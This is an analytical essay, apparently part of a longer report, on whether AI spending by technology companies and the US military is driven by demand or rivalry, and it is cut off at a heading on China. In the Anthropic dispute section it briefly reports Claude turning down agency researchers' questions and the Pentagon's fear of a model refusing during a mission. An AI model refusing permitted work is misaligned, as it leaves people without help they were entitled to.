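Circular financing would weaken the evidence of demand most if AI developers paid for computing mainly with their suppliers' money. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it pays mostly from revenue, which covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, leaving an operating loss of $1.26 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, it had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from 40 cents in early 2025.

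Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic receives 48% of its revenue through those three companies, which are also its investors and suppliers. Most of this revenue is not circular, because it comes from outside customers. A bank that uses Claude through its Amazon account, for example, pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The three companies also buy from Anthropic for themselves, and the 48% figure does not show how much.

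The commitments for future years depend more on investors. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon has invested or conditionally promised about $33 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $40 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Even if Anthropic received all this money and spent it with the two companies, that would cover only about a third of what it has promised them. Customers or other investors must pay the rest. OpenAI has a wider gap between its revenue and its commitments, so more of its suppliers' backlog depends on new funding.

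Chipmakers have also begun to finance their customers. Nvidia agreed in October to buy $3 billion of new Meta shares while Meta expanded its use of Nvidia's products, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. Nvidia and two other chip suppliers together indicated interest in buying up to $5 billion. The full $5 billion would be less than 4% of Meta's capital spending for the year, too little to explain that spending.

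Looking only at these direct links may miss longer loops. A venture fund can invest in a start-up that buys AI services from Anthropic, which pays Amazon, which buys chips from Nvidia. Each company has a paying customer, but the money originally came from an investor hoping the boom would continue. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes testing whether AI spending depends on customers whose revenue depends on other AI spending, but does not carry out the test.

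Debt adds to the danger, since a borrower has to repay it whether or not customers arrive. Companies' ability to borrow varies widely. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter to preserve its reserve of cash and securities, which stood at $265 billion at the end of the quarter. By contrast, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with little revenue apart from AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with such companies and may benefit if they fail, but the yield of nearly 18% on CoreWeave's bonds supports his warning and shows that its lenders still see a risk despite its $132.5 billion backlog.

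The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" from these intertwined investments if AI earns less than expected. Share prices would fall, borrowers would find it harder to repay, and promised revenue would not arrive. This is a reason to think the spending is dangerous, but it isn't evidence of motive, because companies borrow and sign such deals for profit as well as from fear.

### What $100 billion of equipment has to earn

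Under the payback condition from *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the $100 billion of equipment in the earlier example needs to earn about $40 billion a year: $20 billion to recover a fifth of its price, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for a 10% return. If the company charges the 10% only on money it has not yet recovered, as a bank does with a mortgage, the equipment needs to earn about $36 billion. Equipment life matters more, because if new chips made the equipment obsolete after three years instead of five, it would have to earn $53 billion a year rather than $40 billion.

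Alphabet's past spending does fairly well under this condition. At the same ratio, the $91 billion it spent in 2025 would need to earn about $36 billion a year. Google Cloud's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $62 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon's 2025 spending would need to earn about $53 billion a year, and its annualised cloud revenue was about $52 billion higher, though some of that spending went on warehouses.

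This test is generous because not all cloud growth comes from AI, and some of Google's comes from selling chips. It also leaves out the $7.7 billion Alphabet lost in the quarter on activities outside its main divisions, mostly AI research. If Google Cloud had to cover that loss, the $36 billion requirement would rise to about $67 billion, slightly more than the growth in revenue. In one respect the test is strict, because some of the equipment serves Search and YouTube, and their revenue isn't counted.

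The calculation is evidence against the claim that spending was already too high in 2025. It doesn't show whether spending will be too high in 2026, when Alphabet will spend about $200 billion and need a further $80 billion of yearly revenue to justify it. Google Cloud would have to grow by roughly another two-thirds. That is slower than its current pace, but sustaining such growth for several years would be much harder.

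The condition also treats every dollar of revenue alike. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes hyperscalers' spending as "partly defensive" because a company that does not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. A data centre that prevents the loss of $40 billion in existing revenue can be worth building even though it won't raise the company's total revenue. If all the hyperscalers were building mainly defensively, their spending would grow much faster than their sales. Cloud computing sales have grown too fast for that to be the whole explanation.

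### How shareholders reacted

In 2025 shareholders often accepted larger budgets when sales were growing, but they rewarded results more than spending. Meta's shares rose about 11% on 31 July, after it reported strong sales and raised the low end of its spending forecast. Three months later they fell about 11% when it warned of much larger spending in 2026. Alphabet raised its budget the same week, and its shares rose.

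By July 2026 investors were less forgiving. Alphabet's shares fell 7% after it added $15 billion to its budget, and the other hyperscalers' shares fell too. An analyst quoted in Barron's complained that investors were being asked "to underwrite a spending program before its return is visible".

Alphabet was worth trillions of dollars, so the fall in its market value was many times larger than the extra $15 billion. Investors may have expected the increase to lead to years of higher spending. They may also have concluded that competing had become more expensive for everyone, which would explain why other companies' shares fell too.

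The October results allow a closer comparison because four companies with very large budgets reported within about a week. The budgets come from Fitzgerald, and the share figures for Amazon and Microsoft are from after-hours trading.

| Company | 2026 budget, in billions | Change to spending plans | Free cash flow | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135–145 | Low end up $5 billion, future commitments up $125 billion | Negative | −6% |
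| Alphabet | $195–205 | None for 2026, a significant rise in 2027 | Negative | −12% to −13% |
| Amazon | $220 | None for 2026 | Negative | −7% |
| Microsoft | $170 | Down $5 billion because of late deliveries | Positive | +4% |

Meta is the clearest example of investors objecting to spending. Its shares rose in late trading after it published encouraging results, then closed 6.1% lower the next day as investors took in its larger spending commitments, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026). The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

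Alphabet's fall, its worst day since it went public, is harder to interpret. The company spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, and its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, much worse than analysts expected. But the cash flow figure included a one-off $5.2 billion payment for a European fine. Search revenue also grew only 12%, compared with 17% in the previous quarter and 19% in the one before, and some investors feared that AI was hurting Alphabet's most profitable business. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that the cloud business had done its job and that the problem was everything else at the company.

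The fall erased about $500 billion of market value. Investors already knew the 2026 budget, which had not changed. Even if they had decided that all $200 billion of it was wasted, that would explain less than half of the loss, so doubts about Search or later years must have mattered a great deal.

Microsoft's share price rise also suggests that investors do not always punish spending. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, but it beat profit forecasts and still generated cash. Shareholders seem to have objected mainly to spending that a company could not cover from its current business. The technology analyst Luke Lango said Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

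Investors reacted in a similar way to news about customers. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's yearly revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the figure of about $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although the two revenue figures differed because people counted sales through cloud partners differently (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). When OpenAI's missed target became known on 4 December, Oracle's shares fell 9%, while those of Meta, which does not depend on OpenAI's orders, hardly moved.

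### Why companies kept spending

The falls in share prices did not make companies cut their spending plans. Alphabet kept its 2026 budget after July's fall and promised a larger one for 2027, and Meta added to its commitments. This is weak evidence of defensive motives, because managers may not have shared the pessimism of the investors who sold. Managers can see orders that investors cannot, and the growth in cloud revenue gave them reason to think the investors were wrong.

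Some spending was also hard to stop. Alphabet has more than $1 trillion of future commitments, including leases and energy, according to Financial Express' *Why Google shares plunged over 10%*. Leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. A budget in October may therefore reflect decisions from a year earlier. Meta's extra $125 billion is more revealing because it was a new commitment, made after investors had turned against higher spending.

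Mark Zuckerberg can ignore other shareholders because he controls most of Meta's votes, and Alphabet's founders have similar power. But voting control can't explain the AI spending at Amazon or Microsoft, where no founder holds a majority of the votes.

Many investors also kept buying shares in frontier AI companies. Meta increased its October sale of ordinary shares from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever. It priced the shares above the range it had first proposed and ended its first day of trading worth about $2 trillion. Some investors may have preferred a fast-growing developer to the companies paying for the data centres.

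Investors worry both that companies will overspend and that they will fall behind by spending too little, as Reuters noted in its report on Alphabet's results. Critics have accused Pichai of moving too slowly while OpenAI and Anthropic won business customers. On the day of the October results, Alphabet announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, partly to counter the impression that it had fallen behind. An executive who expects blame either way may choose the larger budget, because winning back customers can be harder than recovering from a fall in the share price.

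Companies also have a technical reason to spend. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, points to scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power. The pattern would be useful even to a company with no rivals, but a company with rivals can also use it to estimate how far it will fall behind if it buys less computing power.

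Google's changes to search are better evidence of a defensive motive than the size of any budget. Google now shows AI-written answers above its links, and it acknowledged that this had slowed its advertising revenue growth, according to Business Standard. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already has. A search company with no competitors would therefore have good reason to introduce AI answers slowly. Google has moved quickly, which makes sense if it expects users would otherwise get those answers from OpenAI.

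This supports the claim that rivals drive part of Alphabet's spending, but it doesn't show that the spending is irrational, because losing some advertising revenue to its own product may be Google's best option.

### Companies that did not build

Apple shows that a very large technology company can stay out of the AI building race. It spent about $12.7 billion on capital expenditure in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Subhani reports that Apple also runs AI on Google's chips. Of the seven largest American technology companies, only Apple has not received Yu and colleagues' top score for AI adoption every year since 2023.

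Apple's restraint in AI spending counts against a strong form of herding, in which career fears lead every company to copy its rivals. Its chief executive was a hired manager whom critics accused of falling behind, so he had strong career reasons to spend as the others did. Apple's case is less useful for telling whether companies spend to make new profits or to defend their existing businesses, because both motives were weaker for Apple. It has no cloud business through which to rent out data centres, and people who switch from Google to ChatGPT can keep using an iPhone.

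Meta is a better comparison because it also lacks a large cloud business, and it plans to spend about eleven times as much as Apple did. Meta could be spending more to improve its advertising, since AI helps it choose what its users see. It could also be acting on Zuckerberg's belief in the technology, or on a fear that AI assistants will replace social media as the place where people spend their time. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart unless Meta's filings show how much its advertising earns from each additional data centre.

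Most other large companies have also responded to AI without building data centres. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and capital expenditure across about 500 companies over ten years, and fewer than half a dozen of those companies accounted for the surge in technology spending. A retailer that fears falling behind can subscribe to an AI service. Fear of missing out may therefore be widespread even though it leads only a few companies to build data centres.

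A direct test of rivalry would measure whether one hyperscaler changes its budget after another does. Wachter and Wachter's company-by-company calculation cannot do this, because it leaves out strategic interaction. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon and Google each raised their budgets by $20 billion between January and July 2026, Meta raised the middle of its range by $12.5 billion, and Microsoft's budget went from an estimate of at least $140 billion to $175 billion. Rivalry could explain these increases, but so could the rising demand and component prices that all four companies faced.

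Researchers could learn more from an event that changes one company's budget without changing demand from its rivals' customers. Microsoft's $5 billion budget reduction in October came close to this. Amazon and Google left their budgets unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. But the reduction was small and resulted from late deliveries, which indicate a supply shortage rather than a decision to stop competing, so Microsoft's rivals had no reason to compete less.

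Analysts raised their estimates of the five companies' spending in the 2027 fiscal year by 183% on average, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade, according to the Barron's analysis. If the companies had been carrying out a long-held belief in transformative AI, analysts who listened to them every quarter should have been less surprised, so the companies were probably responding to something new. Orders, component prices and rivals' plans all changed during the period, and the revisions can't show which mattered most.

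### The market's response to a proposed slowdown

Dario Amodei published his call for slower AI development on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it. When markets opened on Monday, shares in companies that supply AI developers fell. Nvidia lost 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An index of chip shares was down 6% during the day, and two makers of chipmaking equipment were down 7% and 8%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026).

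The hyperscalers' shares are more informative about rivalry. If these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a binding truce should make them more valuable, because each could spend less on chips without losing customers, and shareholders would keep the savings. Meta and Amazon were instead down a little over 1.4%. The Nasdaq 100, which includes many technology companies, was down a similar 1.7% in early trading, so investors did not treat the proposal as a way out of a damaging contest.

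They had good reasons not to, even if the contest is real. Few expected the truce to hold. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) report in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* that, before markets opened, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments doubted that companies would accept the current ranking and slow down. Amodei had also asked developers to improve their models more slowly, but had not asked them to stop building data centres. The developers are among the hyperscalers' largest customers, so a slowdown could reduce the hyperscalers' revenue as well as their costs.

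Other news affected prices on the same day. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which probably explains much of the 11% fall in the share price of SoftBank, one of its main investors. Investors also expected American interest rates to rise that week.

Some investors thought a slower pace would help. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X Management, argued that companies would have more time to earn money from what they had already built. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown, because existing models would continue to serve customers. If they are right, current demand would support much of the spending even during a pause. But companies made their existing commitments expecting rapid growth, and they would still owe money on their leases, debt and power contracts if growth slowed.

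## Why the US military wants frontier AI

An army has no share price to fall when it overspends, so evidence of military motives has to come from documents, budgets and the way soldiers use new systems. The Department of War (2026) set out its reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. In it, he orders the department, also known as the Pentagon, to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

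### The reasons in the January strategy

Hegseth calls military AI adoption "a race" and later mentions "the AI arms race". His clearest military reason for adopting AI is to make decisions faster. One planned project would build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. He also wants to analyse more data. He considers two decades of combat records an advantage no other military can copy, and he gives offices that refuse to share data seven days to justify themselves.

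He does not argue that AI will save soldiers' lives, and says little about cost beyond wanting troops to be "more lethal and efficient". Officials make both arguments in the department's budget papers. They cite cost as one reason to replace scattered chips, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) justifies part of the drone budget as protection for American troops against enemy drones. Neither argument explains why the military would want a new language model within weeks of its release.

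Hegseth never names China either, only "adversaries" and "the enemy". Emil Michael, his undersecretary for research and engineering, was more specific at a Senate hearing in May. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Michael called China "the main adversary", accused it of copying American models at a fraction of their cost, and put the American lead at six to 12 months. He said a recent government evaluation had found that the lead was growing. Hegseth also assumes the United States is ahead. Both men therefore seem to fear losing a lead, which fits defence or pre-emption better than catching up. Michael was speaking to senators who help set his budget, so he had a reason to stress the threat.

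At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with the funding for them. Michael replied that the rules needed updating, partly because of what an adversary might do and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. For example, the United States wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and a navy would want such systems even if China had no AI.

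When Hegseth writes about speed, he mostly means how quickly the department adopts AI, and much less often how quickly commanders decide. He wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. This deadline is the part of the strategy that makes least sense without a rival. Deciding faster can help a commander whatever other armies do, but replacing a model after 30 days instead of 90 helps less, unless the new model is far better or an enemy is improving just as quickly.

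### The risk of moving too slowly

Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what its makers intend, but in a memorandum about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. Either way, he would rather act early and make mistakes than wait.

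The argument resembles Pichai's about investing too little. But Pichai was comparing financial losses, whereas the military's mistakes can kill people, so whether it should wait depends heavily on how likely a war is. Suppose that testing a new system for a year would prevent 30 accidental deaths, and that not having it in a major war would lead to 1,000 more deaths. If the chance of war that year is 1%, the delay would cause 10 deaths on average, fewer than the 30 that testing would prevent, so the department should test. If the chance is 5%, the delay would cause 50 deaths on average, so the department should use the system at once.

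Hegseth instructs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which amounts to setting the chance of war at 100%, though he gives no probability himself. In the example, that would justify skipping any test that saved fewer than 1,000 lives.

His argument is often right in wartime. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Ukrainian soldiers can tolerate the failures because many of the drones are cheap and they stop using bad ones. A targeting system shared by analysts across the military is harder to discard, and its errors are harder to see. Steckler also cites the M-16 rifle, which often failed marines in combat after the United States rushed it to Vietnam. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly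 74%, so it may take longer to discover the next such failure.

Hegseth's reasoning, unlike Pichai's, makes little sense without a rival, because the kind of delay he means is dangerous only if there is an enemy. His reasoning therefore reflects a fear of falling behind, but armies routinely prepare for what an enemy might do, and a general who didn't would be negligent.

### What the department asked for, and what Congress offered

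The table shows the main parts of the $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command systems, as summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. It also includes the department's own figure for drones.

| Item | Request, in billions | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 | Data centres and chips, over several years |
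| Putting AI into equipment and daily work | $6.8 | Commercial models and the department's own |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 | Targeting and command software |
| AI research | $2.2 | Military and business uses |
| Drones and defences against them | $74.2 | Mostly aircraft, vessels and interceptors |

Drones are a separate purchase from frontier AI, although politicians and journalists often discuss them together. Adding drones to the AI budget request would more than double it. Human pilots still control most of the drones in Ukraine. Some drones carry AI that helps them reach a target after losing contact with the pilot, and one Ukrainian company sells such a guidance module for $300. Small drones cannot carry enough computing power to run a frontier model.

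DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Defense Department plans to spend $29.5 billion on secure data centres and AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the department's procurement budget contained no money for such infrastructure in 2025 or 2026.

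All of it depends on a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its ordinary spending bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists munitions, missile defence and autonomous systems among the beneficiaries, but not the AI data centres. The administration wanted about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, but the Senate bill adds $3 billion for the group and the House bill provides $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

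Republicans control both committees, so opposition to the president does not explain the gap. The committees objected mainly to the method, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that the department had committed only half the money from an earlier package almost a year after Congress passed it. They also criticised the department for buying new technology too slowly, so they did care about acquiring it. But if they had believed the country was about to lose an AI race, they might have funded the data centres before resolving their objections to the procedure.

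If the package fails, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," Michael told reporters, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. The department might then favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones.

### What soldiers and officials do with the models

The department already has access to frontier models without owning the data centres. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to its 3 million military and civilian personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the department also planned to put xAI's model,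 Grok, on both its classified and unclassified networks.

Much of the planned work, such as writing reports, managing supplies and scheduling maintenance, would be familiar to any large company. The military has also connected frontier models to Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which has been in development since 2017. Maven relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images. An intelligence official whom Steckler cites said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

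The official's figures are the best evidence that a frontier model is useful to the military in its own right, but they measure output rather than results. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, computer vision alone could have processed nearly three times as many. So Claude may have added little to the number of strikes, though it may have helped the military choose between targets or manage with fewer analysts.

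### Is this an arms race if AI is 1% of the budget?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the phrase "arms race". In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that scholars reserve it for above-normal military spending driven by competition between two countries, such as the contest to build battleships in the early 20th century. A couple of years earlier, Bloomberg had searched the US defence budget and found that about 1% went to AI. Scharre said this was "not even a priority" and that, judging by the money, he thought the top priority was the F-35 fighter.

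Scharre believes that the real contest is over adoption. American AI developers may be six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he put the US military at least five years behind the frontier, and perhaps ten, so a one-year lead in developing AI gives it little advantage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* similarly describes Hegseth's strategy as an attempt to spread existing AI through the armed forces faster than China does.

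Whether the 1% figure still holds depends on what one counts. The shares below are of the whole $1,450 billion request.

| What counts as AI | Billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command systems without the new infrastructure | $12.5 | 0.9% |
| The same, with the infrastructure planned for 2027 | $42.0 | 2.9% |
| The same, with all the infrastructure | $58.5 | 4.0% |
| All of the above, with drones and defences against them | $132.7 | 9.2% |

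Scharre's figure is still about right for everything except the data centres, which Congress has not funded. The Senate bill provides $14 billion for the F-35, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is slightly more than the department wants for AI without the data centres. With the data centres, AI would receive three or four times as much as the F-35.

Budget lines also leave out a good deal of AI spending. The cost of AI inside a missile or aircraft can be counted as part of the hardware. Some programmes are secret, such as $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". Scharre says the department has no good figure for its AI spending.

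The largest omission from the budget figures is the money that private investors have already spent. Hegseth plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing in AI. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and the military is one customer among thousands, the military might pay only $100 million to use it. A small budget share can therefore buy a lot of AI, so it is weak evidence that generals consider AI unimportant. The figures also err in the other direction, by counting new data centres that a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop would support AI across the whole federal government.

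Scharre's definition also depends on why spending grows, and an arms race could start from 1%. The request for AI infrastructure has grown abnormally fast, but the administration also asked for 44% more for defence as a whole and wants to buy 85 F-35s, up from 47. When a budget grows this much, a department can fund new projects that it would not have prioritised over its old ones. An AI request that rose while the rest of the budget stayed flat would be better evidence of fear.

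### Why adoption is slow

Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds. He uses autonomous drones as his main case because they are among the hardest systems to adopt.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on small portable hardware than in the laboratory |
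| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units left the drones behind when they deployed |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone |
| Industrial limits | One manufacturer says that avoiding Chinese parts makes a drone 100 times more expensive |
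| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew within a year or so of its contract but needed six more years of development and tests |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks postponed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

Nobody has to manufacture language models or find parts for them, so they avoid several of these problems. But the warship's update was also software, and the captain still preferred to wait.

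Fear of China does not seem to be decisive, since many of these barriers remain. Replicator is the clearest example. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented it in 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, but the programme had no budget line of its own and had to use the armed services' existing money and contracts. Two officials who took part told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason for its poor results.

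Steckler argues that only a threat to national survival removes most of the barriers, and that a possible war with China does not yet feel like one. Even in Ukraine, senior commanders at first resisted cheap drones, and changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory. The Pentagon has also moved quickly when it had a proven design and a war to fight. A small American company copied an Iranian attack drone and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its version was used in combat less than a year later.

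Fear of China also weakens lower in the hierarchy. Hegseth may worry about China's army in 2030, but a squadron commander has more reason to worry about a failed exercise before the next promotion. Danger can also make people more cautious, as it did on the warship. Leaders can therefore sincerely fear China while the military is slow to adopt AI. Their fear explains their requests to Congress better than it explains how the rest of the military behaves.

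### Who else gains from military AI

Officials can want AI because it brings their office money. The 2027 request would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion. Hegseth's strategy gives other units a similar incentive by tying future funding for AI projects mainly to how much people use them and how they affect missions, and by having officials review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A unit might therefore adopt AI for fear of losing money to other units, which would be fear of missing out without a foreign rival.

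Steckler saw how such incentives can mislead. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with Shadow drones, even though the pairing did not make the helicopters more effective in combat. Bureaucratic interests can also work against AI. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more unmanned aircraft because they would "start taking away from manned platforms".

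Some of the strongest claims about military AI come from people who sell it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whose companies make drones, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Both may be sincere, and may have started these businesses because they believed in the danger, but their financial interest is a reason to check whether people who don't sell military AI make the same claims.

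Venture capitalists invested nearly $50 billion in defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier. To earn that money back, they need the Pentagon to become a much larger customer. The Pentagon also wants their capital. Its drone request includes $16.9 billion for purchases that it says are also meant as a "demand signal" to industry. Investors and officials may be engaged in a form of herding, in which each group takes the other's spending as evidence that the technology works.

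It is much harder to say whether lobbying produced the AI request. Steckler's clearest example of successful lobbying concerns a troubled class of warship that members of both parties defended for years to protect manufacturing jobs. Established suppliers may slow AI adoption by keeping old systems in the budget, even as newer companies push for AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid any use the law allows. Anthropic refused. Amodei was concerned that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In February President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On 3 March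 Hegseth barred its products from the department's supply chain, and the department began removing Claude from its systems.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the department under one of the two laws Hegseth had used, finding that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban two to one under the other law, which it said does not require a supplier to have bad motives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during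 a mission. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree.

The ban suggests that the military cares more about deciding how it uses AI than about falling behind. Claude had reportedly increased Maven's capacity fivefold, and Hegseth had just ordered his staff to obtain the latest models within 30 days, yet the department gave up Claude rather than accept its maker's limits. It has been more willing to give up safeguards for the sake of speed. It cut its testing staff, and Hegseth gave a new board the power to waive any requirement not set by law.

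A fear of depending on AI developers could explain both the ban and the planned data centres. Nadella had a similar worry about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that the 30-day target could make the military more dependent on a few developers. A government that owns its computing capacity can more easily replace one developer's model with another's. The California ruling suggests a less strategic motive for the ban, a wish to punish a critic.

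Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had to give up much. Anthropic's contract was capped at $200 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and Google, which signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, although some of their employees resigned in protest. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them and going without frontier models, and that choice would have shown much more about how badly it wants the technology.

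## How China and other states see the competition

American officials and Chinese officers each cite the other country to explain why their own military must hurry. In March 2026 a Chinese television station asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search China's power grids and networks for weaknesses. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called this "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, answered that the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

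### Why defence can look like attack

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states can end up in a security dilemma even if neither wants to attack. With no world government to protect them, each state arms itself, which alarms the other.

One of Jervis's examples is a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built a railway there. If both countries built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered that neither country might build. If both governments would have preferred that, they were in the assurance game described earlier, where each side builds only because it expects the other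 to.

The security dilemma is mildest when defence is cheaper than attack. Suppose one state spends $10 billion on new weapons and its rival needs to spend only $5 billion on defences to feel safe again. The first state responds with $2.5 billion, the rival with $1.25 billion, and the race slows to a stop at about $20 billion in total, whereas it would never end if each side had to match the other dollar for dollar.

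It also helps if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is hard with AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. An inspector could count a rival's chips without learning what they were used for.

A state that seeks superiority for its own sake would keep building after its rival had stopped, while a frightened state would ease off. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers try to gain as much power as they can, because they can never be sure how much is enough. Either kind of state would probably describe its programme as a response to a rival's, since that is the most respectable reason for arming. So the fact that Washington and Beijing both do this is weak evidence that fear is the real cause.

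Governments can think a rival more hostile or less hostile than it is. Leaders who know that their own weapons are defensive often assume that the rival knows it too, so they take its objections as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their attempts to reassure him helped bring disaster on Europe.

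### What Chinese strategists write

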